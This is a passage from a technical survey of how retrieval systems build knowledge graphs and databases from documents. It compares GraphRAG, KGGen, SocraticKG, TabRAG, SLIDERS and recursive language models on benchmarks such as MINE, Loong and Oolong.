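Experiments that start from a complete table or graph measure how well models read structures, but in practice a model usually has to build the structure from prose first, and its mistakes carry over into later answers. Han and colleagues' graph was missing about a third of the answers to HotpotQA questions. Extraction can also distort facts, which is harder to notice than an omission.

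### Six kinds of loss

Each row of this table damages the notes about Alder, Birch and Cedar in a different way.

| Loss | What extraction produces | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Alder's $4.2 million, without the restatement | Alder wrongly beats Birch |
| Lost qualifier or date | (Alder, earned, $4.2 million) and (Alder, earned, $3.8 million) | Nothing shows which figure is current |
| Altered value | $38 million in place of $3.8 million | Alder beats Birch almost tenfold |
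| Invented entry | Birch's $4.0 million in Cedar's empty earnings cell | Cedar ties with Birch |
| Duplicate entity | "Mara Lind" left Alder, and "Lind" chairs Cedar | The short path from Alder to Cedar breaks |
| Unresolved pronoun | (she, chair of, Cedar), or no triple at all | The same path breaks |

The output doesn't show what was omitted. A table with figures for both Alder and Birch looks complete, so nothing in it would lead the model or a person checking it to go back to note 1.

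Extraction into triples easily drops qualifiers because a triple has no slot for a condition. *A2RAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that may make high-leverage trades in a region as long as daily volatility stays below 2.0%. Extraction could reduce this to (Bank A, permitted in, Region X), which is wrong whenever volatility reaches 2.0% or more. The paper also describes a trading firm that appears in one company's records under several names, including "CFH" and "CFH Clearing". If extraction makes a node for each name, the facts about the firm end up in different parts of the graph.

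If a model reads note 3 on its own and can't tell who "she" is, the graph loses the path from Alder to Lind to Cedar. The longer path through Birch survives, but it has three links, so a search that stops after two won't reach Cedar. Keeping "she" as a node may be worse than dropping it, since every other "she" in the collection would share the node and create false paths. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in graphs from OpenIE, an older extraction program that doesn't use a large language model. Nodes such as "it" were often among the most connected in those graphs.

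Their own system, KGGen, has a model merge entities and relations that mean the same thing, such as "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses". This removes duplicates, but it can also merge relations that differ. If KGGen treated "chief executive of" and "chair of" as one relation, the graph might list Lind as the chair of Birch. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that KGGen sometimes merges too much and sometimes too little.

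### How losses add up

Extraction losses compound as search misses do. If each fact survives with probability p, independently of the others, all k facts survive with probability p<sup>k</sup>. With p at 0.9, that is 0.81 for two facts and 0.31 for eleven, the same odds that plain retrieval faced with an average Loong bundle. If search then finds each surviving fact 90% of the time, the system will have all eleven only about 10% of the time (0.81<sup>11</sup>). For all eleven to survive extraction 90% of the time, the extractor would have to preserve 99% of facts.

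Some questions need fewer correct rows. To name the company with the highest earnings out of eleven, a system needs only that company's row, as long as the other rows are either correct or missing. If each row has a 0.9 probability of being extracted correctly, the system would be right 90% of the time. Ranking all eleven companies requires every row. Altered values are a greater risk than missing ones when naming the top company, because one inflated figure in any of the other ten rows can put the wrong company first.

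Losses are often not independent. KGGen lists the entities in a text before it looks for relations between them, so if Mara Lind is missing from the list, every fact about her is lost too. An extractor may handle eleven reports with the same layout correctly, or fail at the same line in all of them. When losses cluster, the chance that all the facts a question needs survive is higher than p<sup>k</sup> and can be as high as p, but the questions that fail may lose nearly all their facts. If an extractor writes only a dozen or so triples for each article, one fact may push out another, and the chance can fall below p<sup>k</sup>.

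Repetition also raises a fact's chance of surviving extraction. If two chunks state the same fact and extraction handles them independently, the fact survives 99% of the time when p is 0.9. This probably helps preserve a company's name or main product, but not an accounting restatement mentioned only once, in a footnote.

### Measuring what survives

Mo and colleagues built a benchmark, MINE (Measure of Information in Nodes and Edges), to estimate how much extraction preserves. It has 100 articles of about 1,000 words each, which a language model wrote on topics from art to ethics. A model picked 15 facts from each article, and the researchers checked them by hand. The extractor being tested turns each article into a graph. For each fact, MINE retrieves the nodes closest in meaning and everything within two links of them, and a judge model decides whether the fact follows from this material.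 KGGen preserved 66.07% of the facts, Microsoft's GraphRAG 47.80% and OpenIE 29.84%.

The judge can accept a fact even when the graph is missing part of it. For example, it accepted the fact that decentralization gives cryptocurrency users more control over their funds. KGGen's graph had one triple for cryptocurrencies being decentralized and another for their providing control over funds, but neither links the control to the decentralization. The articles are also general essays, which are an easier test than accounts or contracts. And because each graph covers only one article, MINE can't be used to find duplicates or contradictions between documents.

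In *SocraticKG*, Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran MINE with five extracting models and added a simpler competitor, direct extraction, which turns an article into triples with a single prompt and then merges synonyms. Their own system first has the model write questions and answers about the article, covering who, what, when, where, why and how, and using names instead of pronouns. It then extracts triples from each question-answer pair.

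They also measured fragmentation:

fragmentation = (C − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of nodes and C is the number of separate pieces they form. A graph in one piece scores 0 and a graph with no links scores 1. If extraction kept only (Mara Lind, left, Alder) and (Lind, chair of, Cedar) from the notes, the graph would have four nodes in two pieces and score 0.33. Merging "Mara Lind" and "Lind" into one node would lower the score to 0.

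The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4 as the extractor. The last column comes from a separate test on 800 path questions from HotpotQA. The search started from the triple closest to the question and followed at most three links, and GPT-4.1 answered from what the search found.

| Method | Facts kept on MINE | Triples per article | Fragmentation | Path questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
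| Direct extraction | 86.8% | 44 | 0.127 | 39.9% |
| GraphRAG | 52.3% | 16 | 0.067 | 52.1% |
| KGGen | 69.1% | 64 | 0.052 | 46.8% |
| SocraticKG | 96.3% | 148 | 0.039 | 56.4% |
| Plain retrieval | – | – | – | 47.9% |

Direct extraction kept more facts than GraphRAG and KGGen with all five models, but its graphs were the most fragmented with four of them. With Qwen2.5-7B, KGGen's graphs were more fragmented. SocraticKG kept the most facts but used nearly four times as many tokens as direct extraction. If each fact were lost independently, SocraticKG would preserve all eleven facts for a question about 66% of the time, compared with 21% for direct extraction.

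A better extracting model doesn't necessarily fix the problem. On MINE, direct extraction improved from 66.5% with Qwen2.5-7B to 86.8% with Claude Sonnet 4, but GraphRAG stayed between 48.5% and 59.7% and did best with Qwen, the weakest of the five models. GraphRAG's design seems to limit its score, since 16 triples can't hold much of a 1,000-word article. But MINE may underrate GraphRAG, because the test scores nodes and relations and probably doesn't count GraphRAG's community reports.

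The last column is more surprising, because GraphRAG kept 35 points fewer of the facts than direct extraction but scored 12 points higher on the path questions. Fragmentation could explain some of this, since a search that follows links can't cross a gap. It can't be the only explanation, because KGGen's graphs were less fragmented than GraphRAG's and still did worse. GraphRAG's relations are often whole sentences, which may have preserved details that KGGen's short relations lost. The test also started every search from a single triple, which puts fragmented graphs at a disadvantage. Plain retrieval is a weak baseline here, because it received only three 500-character chunks.

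MINE counts missing facts, but a graph can also contain wrong ones. Choi and colleagues had five people check every triple that Qwen2.5-7B extracted from three of the articles. The text supported about 86% of the triples from direct extraction, 84% of those from SocraticKG and 75% of those from a version of SocraticKG without the six question words. The check doesn't separate invented facts from altered ones, and it didn't involve tables with empty cells, where models may be more likely to invent facts. Three articles are also too few to rank the methods. But a method that omits fewer facts may introduce more errors. SocraticKG produced twice as many triples as direct extraction with this model, so if these rates held for all 100 articles, its graphs would contain about 620 unsupported triples, compared with 270 for direct extraction.

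### Contradictions, rare facts and dense graphs

When a model extracts triples from each chunk separately, no step compares them with those already in the graph. *MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of conflict that result. Two facts may be unable to both be true, such as 1643 and 1645 for Isaac Newton's year of birth. They may be true at different times, as when two triples name different presidents of the United States. Or they may differ in detail, as when one triple gives a person's birthplace as Shanghai and another gives it as China.

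The last type isn't really a contradiction, and some of the others appear only because extraction dropped a qualifier. Newton was born in 1642 on the calendar then used in England and in 1643 on the modern one, so a graph could correctly hold both years. Alder's two earnings figures look incompatible only if extraction has dropped the word "restated". A system that deletes the older figure would get the comparison with Birch right but could no longer answer a question about what Alder first reported.

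MemGraphRAG tries to resolve conflicts between triples by rechecking their sources. When a new triple resembles an existing one, a model reads the source passages for both, then discards one, merges them or adds a date. Removing this step lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 69.40% to 66.95%.

The system also hides rare types of triple because it assumes they are mostly off-topic. In a collection about cancer drugs, "drug treats disease" appears many times, while "patient prefers tea" might appear once. In a preliminary test on medical questions, Wu and colleagues filtered out 40% of triples by the rarity of their type, and accuracy rose from 64.85% to 65.28%. The gain is too small to mean much, but even so large a cut did not lower accuracy. The starting score matches the one they report for HippoRAG2, which answers from original passages, so the questions may not have depended on those triples.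 A rarity filter would be risky for the notes, because "company restated earnings" occurs only once in them and decides the comparison between Alder and Birch.

To test how much a cleaner graph helps, Wu and colleagues gave MemGraphRAG's graph to four other systems and left their search methods unchanged. Average accuracy over five question sets rose by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. HippoRAG2, for example, went from 56.77 to 56.96, while MemGraphRAG's own search scored 59.68 with the same graph. Nearly all of MemGraphRAG's lead over HippoRAG2 therefore came from its search method. The other systems may not be built to exploit a cleaner graph, but anyone already running one of them would gain little from better extraction of this kind.

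The same swap is a rough test of whether denser graphs lead to better answers. On HotpotQA, nodes in MemGraphRAG's graph had an average of 8.92 links, compared with 1.56 in GraphRAG's own graph. Using the denser graph raised GraphRAG's accuracy on that set from 47.55 to 48.00. MemGraphRAG links similar entities, so some of its extra links don't add facts, which may be why they helped so little. Extracting more triples doesn't always preserve more facts either. KGGen produced 64 triples per article, compared with 44 for direct extraction, but preserved fewer of the facts on MINE.

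More detail in the graph doesn't guarantee better answers either. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 graph-based methods on the same question sets with Llama 3 8B. LightRAG's graph, which adds descriptions and keywords to its entities and relations, was among the most resource-intensive to build. HippoRAG, whose graph has only names and relations, scored higher than every version of LightRAG on five of the six sets of specific questions. The two systems also search differently, which may explain part of the gap.

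### Do the repairs work?

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG*, tested two ways to restore information lost during extraction, separately and together, in a system called TCR-QF.

The first repair restores context. For each triple the search returns, the system finds the most similar sentence in the source documents and attaches it. The second repair extracts more facts once the question is known. The model drafts an answer and lists the information still missing. The system searches the original text for that information, adds new triples to the graph and tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

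These are the exact-match scores on 1,200 questions from each set, with GPT-4o-mini. The baseline is Think-on-Graph, in which a model explores the graph link by link and answers from triples.

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| Triples only | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Triples with source sentences | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Triples with question-driven extraction | 56.8 | 51.5 |
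| Both repairs | 59.8 | 55.8 |

Both repairs work, and their effects partly overlap. Source sentences added 7 or 8 points on each dataset. Question-driven extraction added about 17 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 10 on HotpotQA, so missing facts seem to have hurt scores more than facts stored without their context. With source sentences already in place, the first round of extra extraction raised the 2WikiMultiHopQA score from 48.1 to 55.5, and the next nine rounds together added 4.3 points. The extra extraction gave the graph only 15% more links, about nine per question. These few facts chosen for the question helped far more than the added density in MemGraphRAG's graph.

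The gain from the second repair is less clearly due to extraction alone. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that took new triples from the model's own draft answers, without searching the documents again. With source sentences added, this version scored 53.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, achieving about half of the improvement from 48.1 to 59.8. That half may come from the model's memory or from the extra attempts. The rest could come from searching the text repeatedly, whether or not the results become triples. A version that ran the same searches but gave the model the retrieved chunks instead of triples would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

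The first repair would only partly fix the notes example. The sentence most similar to the triple (Alder, earned, $4.2 million) is "Alder earned $4.2 million in 2024." Attaching it restores the year but not the restatement, which is in the next sentence. Returning the whole chunk would bring back both sentences. Extraction that begins with the question would probably find the restatement too, because the question is about the latest figures.

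Liu and colleagues designed A2RAG to return whole chunks of source text when the graph doesn't provide enough evidence. The system first searches the immediate neighbours of the entities in the question, then looks for nodes that connect several of those entities. If a model rates the triples from these two steps as insufficient, the system ranks nodes across the whole graph and fetches the source chunks behind the best ones. To simulate lossy extraction, they deleted random nodes and their links. They then measured recall, the share of the necessary evidence that appeared in the top five results, on 200 questions from each set.

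| System | HotpotQA, full graph | HotpotQA, 40% of nodes deleted | 2WikiMultiHopQA, full graph | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 40% of nodes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 67.5 | 44.5 | 63.8 | 41.0 |
| A2RAG | 73.6 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 55.4 |
| Plain retrieval | 59.0 | 58.0 | 54.2 | 53.4 |

With 40% of the graph's nodes missing, LightRAG did worse than plain retrieval, and A2RAG did only about 2 points better. That lead may be little more than noise, because plain retrieval's score also moved by about a point, even though it doesn't use the graph and the text hadn't changed. A2RAG's fallback therefore prevents a collapse but preserves little of the graph's advantage. Better recall didn't always produce better answers either. With the full graph, A2RAG had higher recall on HotpotQA than LightRAG's best version but a lower F1, at 43.7 against 46.5.

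Random deletion is also easier to handle than real extraction in one respect, because it leaves gaps that a system can detect. On HotpotQA, 83% of questions ended at one of A2RAG's first two steps, which use triples as evidence. If the graph had Alder's $4.2 million and Birch's $4.0 million, the model would probably treat that as enough to answer, and the system would never fetch note 1. A fallback triggered by missing facts can't catch one that is present but out of date. Giving the model the source chunks every time avoids this problem but makes prompts longer.

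Zhou and colleagues' results support keeping the source chunks in the prompt. On PopQA, a set of lookup questions, plain retrieval answered 60.8% correctly. Three methods that gave the model only material from the graph scored 17.1%, 45.6% and 47.7%, and the lowest score was below that of the model with no documents (28.6%). One of the three, DALK, beat plain retrieval on MultiHop-RAG, by 54.0% to 50.6%, so bare triples can be enough when the graph contains the right path. Including chunks isn't enough if the graph leads to the wrong ones. LightRAG's three versions pass on source chunks but scored between 20.9% and 41.2% on PopQA, while HippoRAG, which uses its graph to rank chunks, reached 59.9%.

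### When the original is a table

The arguments for keeping the original text assume that it is prose, but many company reports and scientific papers contain printed tables, which lose information when converted to plain text. Suppose a report prints the three companies' earnings in a table, with one column for the first figure and another for the latest. A program that reads across the page might produce "Alder $4.2 million $3.8 million Birch $4.0 million $4.0 million". This keeps every number, but the column headings appear earlier in the text, so a model has to work out which heading belongs to which figure. If a row has a blank cell, its later values can shift into the wrong column.

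In *TabRAG*, Si, Qu and colleagues (2026) address this by storing each cell with its labels. Their system finds the tables in an image of the page and cuts them out. A model that can read images then writes a record for every cell, with the row name, column name, value and unit. Alder's restated figure would become a record with the row "Alder", the column "2024 earnings, latest", the value 3.8 and the unit "$ million". The system also generates a few examples from the collection's tables to guide the model.

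One test compared several ways of reading pages on five sets of questions, mostly about financial reports, scientific papers and Wikipedia tables. The same 8B model answered every question and always received the correct page, so search errors could not affect the results. Average accuracy was 52.8% with PyTesseract, which reads text line by line, and 69.6% when a Qwen model transcribed the page in the ordinary way, usually keeping tables as rows and columns of text. Accuracy rose to 80.6% with TabRAG's records, which the same Qwen model wrote. Transcription by GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, reached only 71.7%.

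Nearly half of TabRAG's 11-point gain over Qwen's ordinary transcription came from one set of financial questions, TAT-DQA, where accuracy rose from 66.3% to 92.6%. On the other four sets, it rose by between 3 and 15 points. Some of the gain came from cutting tables out of the page rather than from the format of the records. Without that step, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on TAT-DQA and by 8.7 on a set of scanned business documents. A stronger answering model might need less help with the headings.

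TabRAG's records were slightly worse than Qwen's ordinary transcription for finding the right page, scoring 82.0 against 83.1 on a measure of how high the correct page ranked. Si and colleagues suggest searching with another system and giving TabRAG's records to the model that answers, which is the reverse of using a graph to find prose for the model to read.

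## Comparison and counting questions: tables that are queried rather than read

TabRAG gives a model its records as text, and StructRAG its tables, so the model has to compare the figures itself. A system can instead load the records into a database and have a model write a query, which a program then runs. This should help most with comparison questions that span many documents. It should also help with counting questions, such as "How many of these companies have no long-term debt?", because they too depend on the same attribute of every item. Researchers often call both kinds aggregation questions.

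### Why searching and reading fall short

Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, give the example of asking "Who is the youngest candidate?" about a collection of CVs. The answer depends on every CV, but plain retrieval returns a fixed number of chunks. A system that returns ten chunks can't cover 100 CVs, however good its search is. Embeddings also handle conditions such as "before 2020" or "greater than 200 kg" poorly.

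Returning more chunks only partly helps, because calculating the exact average age requires all 100 CVs. A search with an independent 99% chance of finding each CV would find all 100 only 37% of the time.

Long-context reading doesn't miss documents if they all fit in the window, but models are poor at adding up what they read. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, built a test of this. The synthetic part strings together a long list of short texts, each with a date and a user ID. Each text belongs to a category, such as positive or negative, which the model has to work out. The questions ask which category is most common, how many texts belong to it, or how the mix changed after a certain date. Single texts are easy to classify, because Bertsch and colleagues removed any that two weaker models both got wrong. For numerical answers the score is

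score = 0.75<sup>|error|</sup>,

so a count that is off by one scores 0.75 and a count that is off by five scores 0.24.

Most models scored below 50% with 128,000 tokens of text. To find out why, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct category next to each text, so that the models only had to find the relevant items and count them. This raised their scores by 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in the counting rather than in classifying the texts.

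Some models also left some questions unanswered. With 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its reasoning allowance on 45% of the questions and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than GPT-5 on the questions it attempted (52.8% against 44.5%), but it attempted only 32% of them, against 83% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 about 17%. A larger allowance or a different prompt might raise these scores.

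Searching repeatedly didn't help either. The other part of Oolong asks questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, such as how often players cast a certain spell. Fans had tallied the answers by hand. When GPT-5 could search the transcript and run code for up to five steps, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the one or two episodes in full.

### What a query does

A database could hold the earnings from the three notes like this:

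| company | year | earnings | status | source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2024 | 4.2 | superseded | note 1, first sentence |
| Alder | 2024 | 3.8 | current | note 1, second sentence |
| Birch | 2024 | 4.0 | current | note 2, first sentence |

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. This query asks whether Alder or Birch earned more in 2024, on the latest figures:

```sql
SELECT company, earnings
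FROM reported_earnings
WHERE year = 2024
  AND status = 'current'
  AND company IN ('Alder', 'Birch')
ORDER BY earnings DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The WHERE lines keep only the two companies' current figures, 3.8 for Alder and 4.0 for Birch. ORDER BY sorts them largest first, and LIMIT 1 returns the top row, Birch.

With small changes, the same query can count companies. To find how many earned more than $3.9 million, it would start with SELECT COUNT(*), add the condition earnings > 3.9, and drop the list of companies and the last two lines. It would return 1. Without the condition on status, it would return 2, because it would also count Alder's superseded figure. A model reading the table might notice that Alder appears twice, but a program counts every row that meets the conditions.

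### How SLIDERS builds its database

SLIDERS is the most thoroughly tested system of this kind. Joshi, Shethia and colleagues at Stanford described it in *Contexts are Never Long Enough* (April 2026) and later revised the paper under the title *SLIDERS* (2026). GPT-4.1-mini does the extraction and GPT-4.1 handles most of the other steps.

The system first cuts each document into chunks, without breaking up paragraphs or tables. It attaches the document's title, a short description and the relevant headings to each chunk. Without this context, a chunk from a balance sheet might contain the number 1,740 with nothing to show whose it is.

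A model then designs the tables, using the question and descriptions of the documents. This design, called a schema, gives each column a type, a unit and a scale, so "$1.23 billion" becomes 1230 in a column measured in millions of dollars. For the question about Alder and Birch, the columns might be company, year, earnings and the date of the figure.

SLIDERS also rewrites the question for the extracting model, so that it collects facts instead of trying to answer too early. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a request for the second poem about the Great Wall. If the first chunk has one such poem and the second has two, a model that sees only the second chunk may pick the second poem there, which is the third overall. The rewritten request would ask for every poem about the Great Wall.

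Before SLIDERS extracts anything from a chunk, a model checks whether the chunk contains relevant information, because models tended to invent values when a chunk had nothing to put in the table. In a sample of 516 chunks from questions that SLIDERS got wrong, this check rejected 282, only one of them by mistake.

The extracting model fills in rows from the remaining chunks. It stores each value with its provenance, the exact quotation that supports it, and a short reason for the choice. Joshi and colleagues checked 410 facts and found 99% of them correct, although this check can't detect facts missing from the table.

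The next step, reconciliation, handles rows that overlap or conflict. A model picks the columns that identify a record, such as company and year, and makes the names consistent, so that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" become one person. It groups the rows by those columns, reviews the quotations and reasons in each group, and writes SQL to delete duplicates, combine partial rows or choose between conflicting values. Alder's two figures would land in the same group, and the word "restated" in the second quotation would show which one is current. The revised system also compares each change with the intended one and undoes it if they differ.

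One Loong question is about the accounts payable of a company called BioLargo, excluding accrued expenses. The company's balance sheet lists "accounts payable and accrued expenses" of $1,740 thousand, which a later note splits into $1,663 thousand of accounts payable and $77 thousand of accrued payroll. SLIDERS extracted both the 1,740 and the 1,663. The correct answer is 1,663, but Loong's reference answer is 1,740. Loong's financial answers are based on values that GPT-4o extracted, so this is probably an extraction error in the benchmark.

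Finally, a model writes a query to answer the question, looks at the result and revises the query if necessary.

### Results when the text fits in the window

Joshi and colleagues tested SLIDERS on three sets of questions whose documents fit in GPT-4.1's million-token context window. FinanceBench has 150 questions, each about a single company filing, so it mostly tests lookup and arithmetic. The other two sets are a sample of Loong and 192 synthetic Oolong questions with 256,000 tokens of text.

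One baseline, LongRAG, is plain retrieval with much longer chunks. Another, DocETL, extracts records from each chunk, as SLIDERS does, but then gives them all to a model to read. A third, the recursive language model, keeps the text outside the prompt and writes programs that search it, split it and send pieces to a smaller model.

| Method | FinanceBench | Loong | Oolong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 62.67 | 54.35 | 11.32 |
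| LongRAG | 72.00 | 59.10 | 22.00 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 75.33 | 61.28 | 22.00 |
| DocETL | 63.33 | 75.03 | 49.00 |
| Recursive language model (GPT-5) | 75.33 | 72.64 | 51.42 |
| GPT-4.1, long-context reading | 82.00 | 76.74 | 45.56 |
| SLIDERS with GPT-4.1 | 89.33 | 78.57 | 64.67 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, long-context reading | 84.67 | 74.78 | 24.89 |
| SLIDERS with Qwen3.5 122B | 82.10 | 75.70 | 68.00 |

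With GPT-4.1, SLIDERS beat reading the text directly by 7.3 points on FinanceBench, 1.8 on Loong and 19.1 on Oolong. (The paper's abstract gives an average lead of 6.6 points, but these three leads average 9.4.) With Qwen, SLIDERS gained 43 points on Oolong and less than a point on Loong, but lost 2.6 on FinanceBench. The gain was large with both models only on Oolong, where nearly every item in the text affects the answer.

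Long-context reading is a fairer baseline in this comparison than plain retrieval. Plain retrieval returned only five chunks for each Loong question, too few to cover the 11 documents that a question involves on average.

StructRAG's tables beat long-context reading by 15 to 29 points on Loong's comparison questions, with a much weaker model. SLIDERS may have a larger lead on those questions than on the rest of Loong. The scores can't confirm this, because the paper breaks them down by task for SLIDERS but not for GPT-4.1.

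SLIDERS's scores varied greatly with the kind of document: 91.3% on English research papers, 89.2% on Chinese financial reports, 74.8% on English financial reports and 59.9% on Chinese legal documents. The legal documents were the only group on which it did worse than plain reading. Joshi and colleagues explain that these documents are short, at around 16,000 tokens, and that the task is to classify them, so cutting them up and reconciling the pieces adds steps without benefit. The questions may also be poorly suited to tables, because matching a verdict to the facts of a case takes judgement about the whole text, and it's hard to know in advance which columns would capture what matters. Structures extracted by GPT-4o also led to poor scores on Loong's legal questions in experiments by Liang and colleagues.

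### What the query adds

SLIDERS differs from long-context reading in several ways. Joshi and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it on a validation set to see which parts mattered.

| Version | FinanceBench | Loong | Oolong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.00 | 84.37 | 64.67 |
| Extraction from the whole text at once | 70.00 | 79.72 | 40.00 |
| No reconciliation | 76.70 | 82.84 | 62.42 |
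| No reconciliation or SQL (a model reads the table) | 70.00 | 84.45 | 58.62 |

Extracting from small chunks made the biggest difference. When a model had to extract everything from the full text at once, the Oolong score fell by almost 25 points, to below what GPT-4.1 scored by just reading the text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had run into the same difficulty in *DocTabQA*, where they asked GPT-4 to answer questions about long financial documents by producing tables, and it struggled to produce well-formed ones. To address this, they first found the relevant sentences, then had the model write the table's headings before filling in the cells.

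The effect of SQL alone is the difference between the last two rows, since neither version reconciles the data. SQL added 6.7 points on FinanceBench and 3.8 on Oolong but lowered the Loong score by 1.6. On Loong, a model that read the unreconciled table did as well as the full system. With about 11 documents, the table has only a few rows, so a capable model can compare them by reading them.

On Oolong, reading the extracted table scored 58.62, while GPT-4.1 scored 45.56 by reading the original text. The two figures may come from slightly different sets of questions, but they suggest that about two-thirds of SLIDERS's 19-point lead comes from having a table and the rest from reconciling and querying it. The 13-point gain from the table is larger than the gain in Bertsch and colleagues' test, where the correct categories were included in the text. An extracted table also supplies the categories,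 but it removes the rest of the text.

Exact arithmetic didn't make counting easy either. SLIDERS answered all of Oolong's questions about dates correctly and 80% of those about users, but it scored only 60.3% on plain counts. A program counts correctly, but it includes any text that the extracting model put in the wrong category. When models read the text themselves, counting limits their scores more than classification does, but using a program to count removes the counting errors and leaves the classification errors.

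### Collections too large to read

The case for a database is stronger when no model can read all the documents at once. Joshi and colleagues made two such collections. WikiCeleb100 has Wikipedia articles on 100 celebrities, totaling 3.9 million tokens, with 22 questions about when and in which industry they made their debuts. FinQ100 has 100 companies' quarterly filings, totaling 36 million tokens, with 25 questions about long-term borrowing. SLIDERS builds one database for each collection, guided by a single sample question such as "Which company has the lowest long-term borrowing?", and uses that database for all the other questions.

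Some of the scores below come from the revised paper, which includes several baseline runs on FinQ100 that the first version left out as too expensive.

| Method | WikiCeleb100 | FinQ100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 31.41 | 5.00 |
| LongRAG | 43.20 | 28.87 |
| GraphRAG | 48.59 | 7.00 (with Qwen) |
| DocETL | 54.26 | 16.00 (ten filings only) |
| Recursive language model (GPT-5) | 59.80 | 28.00 |
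| SLIDERS with GPT-4.1 | 78.91 | 55.22 |
| SLIDERS with Qwen3.5 122B | 76.92 | 60.18 |

In the text of the first version, the next best result on FinQ100 after SLIDERS is plain retrieval's 5%, but the table in that version lists LongRAG at 28.87%. SLIDERS's lead is therefore 26 points rather than 50, which is still large.

The question sets are small, though. A 19-point lead on 22 questions is about four correct answers. The questions also overlap. One asks for the three most common countries of birth and another for the top two, so a system that gets one right will probably get both. On FinQ100, the recursive language model scored 7.4 on ten filings in the first version of the paper and 28.00 on all 100 in the second, where it received every question at once and could reuse its work. Because this baseline's score depends so much on the set-up, it may have room to improve further.

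The questions also suit the method. Joshi and colleagues wrote them by recombining the columns they had extracted, and all but five in each set can be answered with SQL alone. A few would probably occur only to someone looking at a database, such as whether companies with registration numbers in one range borrow more than those in another. People produced the answer key by checking and correcting SLIDERS's own output. If they checked only the values in the table, the key might also lack facts that SLIDERS had missed. In the revised paper, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that both sets favour systems that extract and reuse evidence, but say they meant to test that ability.

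Reconciliation mattered far more here than on the smaller sets. Without it, SLIDERS fell from 78.91 to 60.50 on WikiCeleb100, about level with the recursive language model, and from 55.22 to 35.81 on FinQ100, only 7 points above LongRAG. Most of its lead over the best baseline depends on cleaning up the rows. The filings produced 685 rows when the correct table has 105, so a query that counted companies or averaged their debts without this cleanup would be badly wrong.

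Joshi and colleagues compared the cleaned table with one they had reconciled by hand and found that it still had many errors. Of 100 rows for FinQ100 that matched the correct table, 65 had the right value. In another 15, the right value was among the extracted candidates but the model chose a different one. In the remaining 20, extraction had never produced the right value. About half of the rows in the final table were extras, mainly because the model had failed to match different versions of 16 companies' names. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the system isn't reliable enough to do financial analysis unsupervised. They suggest that a person check the table against the stored quotations before anyone queries it, which should be faster than extracting the figures by hand.

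### Spreading the cost over many questions

SLIDERS is slow for a single question about ordinary documents, taking two to three minutes and costing 76 cents on average. About 40% of that goes to matching names.

When people ask many questions about the same documents, the time and money spent building a database are spread across those questions. SLIDERS took about 16 minutes to build the WikiCeleb100 database and about 25 seconds to answer each question after that. The whole set cost $13.10. GraphRAG needed 2.3 hours and $182 to index the same articles, and its answers were much worse. On FinQ100, SLIDERS cost $34.63 in total.

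Joshi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 would have cost $171.60 on WikiCeleb100 and $1,800 on FinQ100 if its context window were large enough. These estimates assume that the model rereads the whole collection for every question, at $2 per million tokens. Reading the celebrity articles once would cost $7.80, so the database is cheaper once two questions have been asked. Reading the filings once would cost $72, so the database is cheaper even for a single question, partly because a smaller model does the extraction. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which would reduce the difference in cost when questions come close together.

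These savings depend on the schema. A table built for a question about borrowing can't be used to answer one about the number of employees, and SLIDERS has no step for adding a column later. It includes extra columns for related questions, but choosing them requires guessing what people will ask, which is also a problem for graphs built in advance. The two collections don't test how well the extra columns cover new questions, because all their questions came from columns that the system had already extracted.

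### Programs that work on the raw text

Recursive language models avoid that guess because they keep the original text and decide what to extract after seeing each question. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) load the text into a Python session as a variable. The main model starts with only the text's length and opening words, and writes code to look at parts of it. It can call another model on each part in a loop, and it stores the results in new variables. For a counting question, it could have a smaller model classify every line and then add up the results in code. This is extraction followed by a query, but the table is temporary and the model designs it as it goes.

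On 50 Oolong questions with 131,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read the text directly and 56.0 as a recursive language model. It scored 36.0 when it could run code but not call another model, because code can't identify what a sentence means and the model had to rely on keywords. The gain over direct reading was much larger on a harder version of the test, which asks for all pairs of items that meet some condition. GPT-5's F1 on that version rose from 0.1 to 58.0, and to 76.0 when the models it called could make their own calls, up to three levels deep.

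More levels don't always help. Qwen3-Coder's score on Oolong fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the code the model wrote. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, warns of redundant calls, long delays and sharply higher token use.

In the revised SLIDERS paper, Joshi and colleagues also tested a recursive language model, which writes its own programs, using the same models as SLIDERS (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini). On Oolong it scored 52.00, compared with 45.56 for reading and 64.67 for SLIDERS, so it achieved about a third of SLIDERS's gain over reading. On Loong it scored 60.13, far below the 76.74 for reading.

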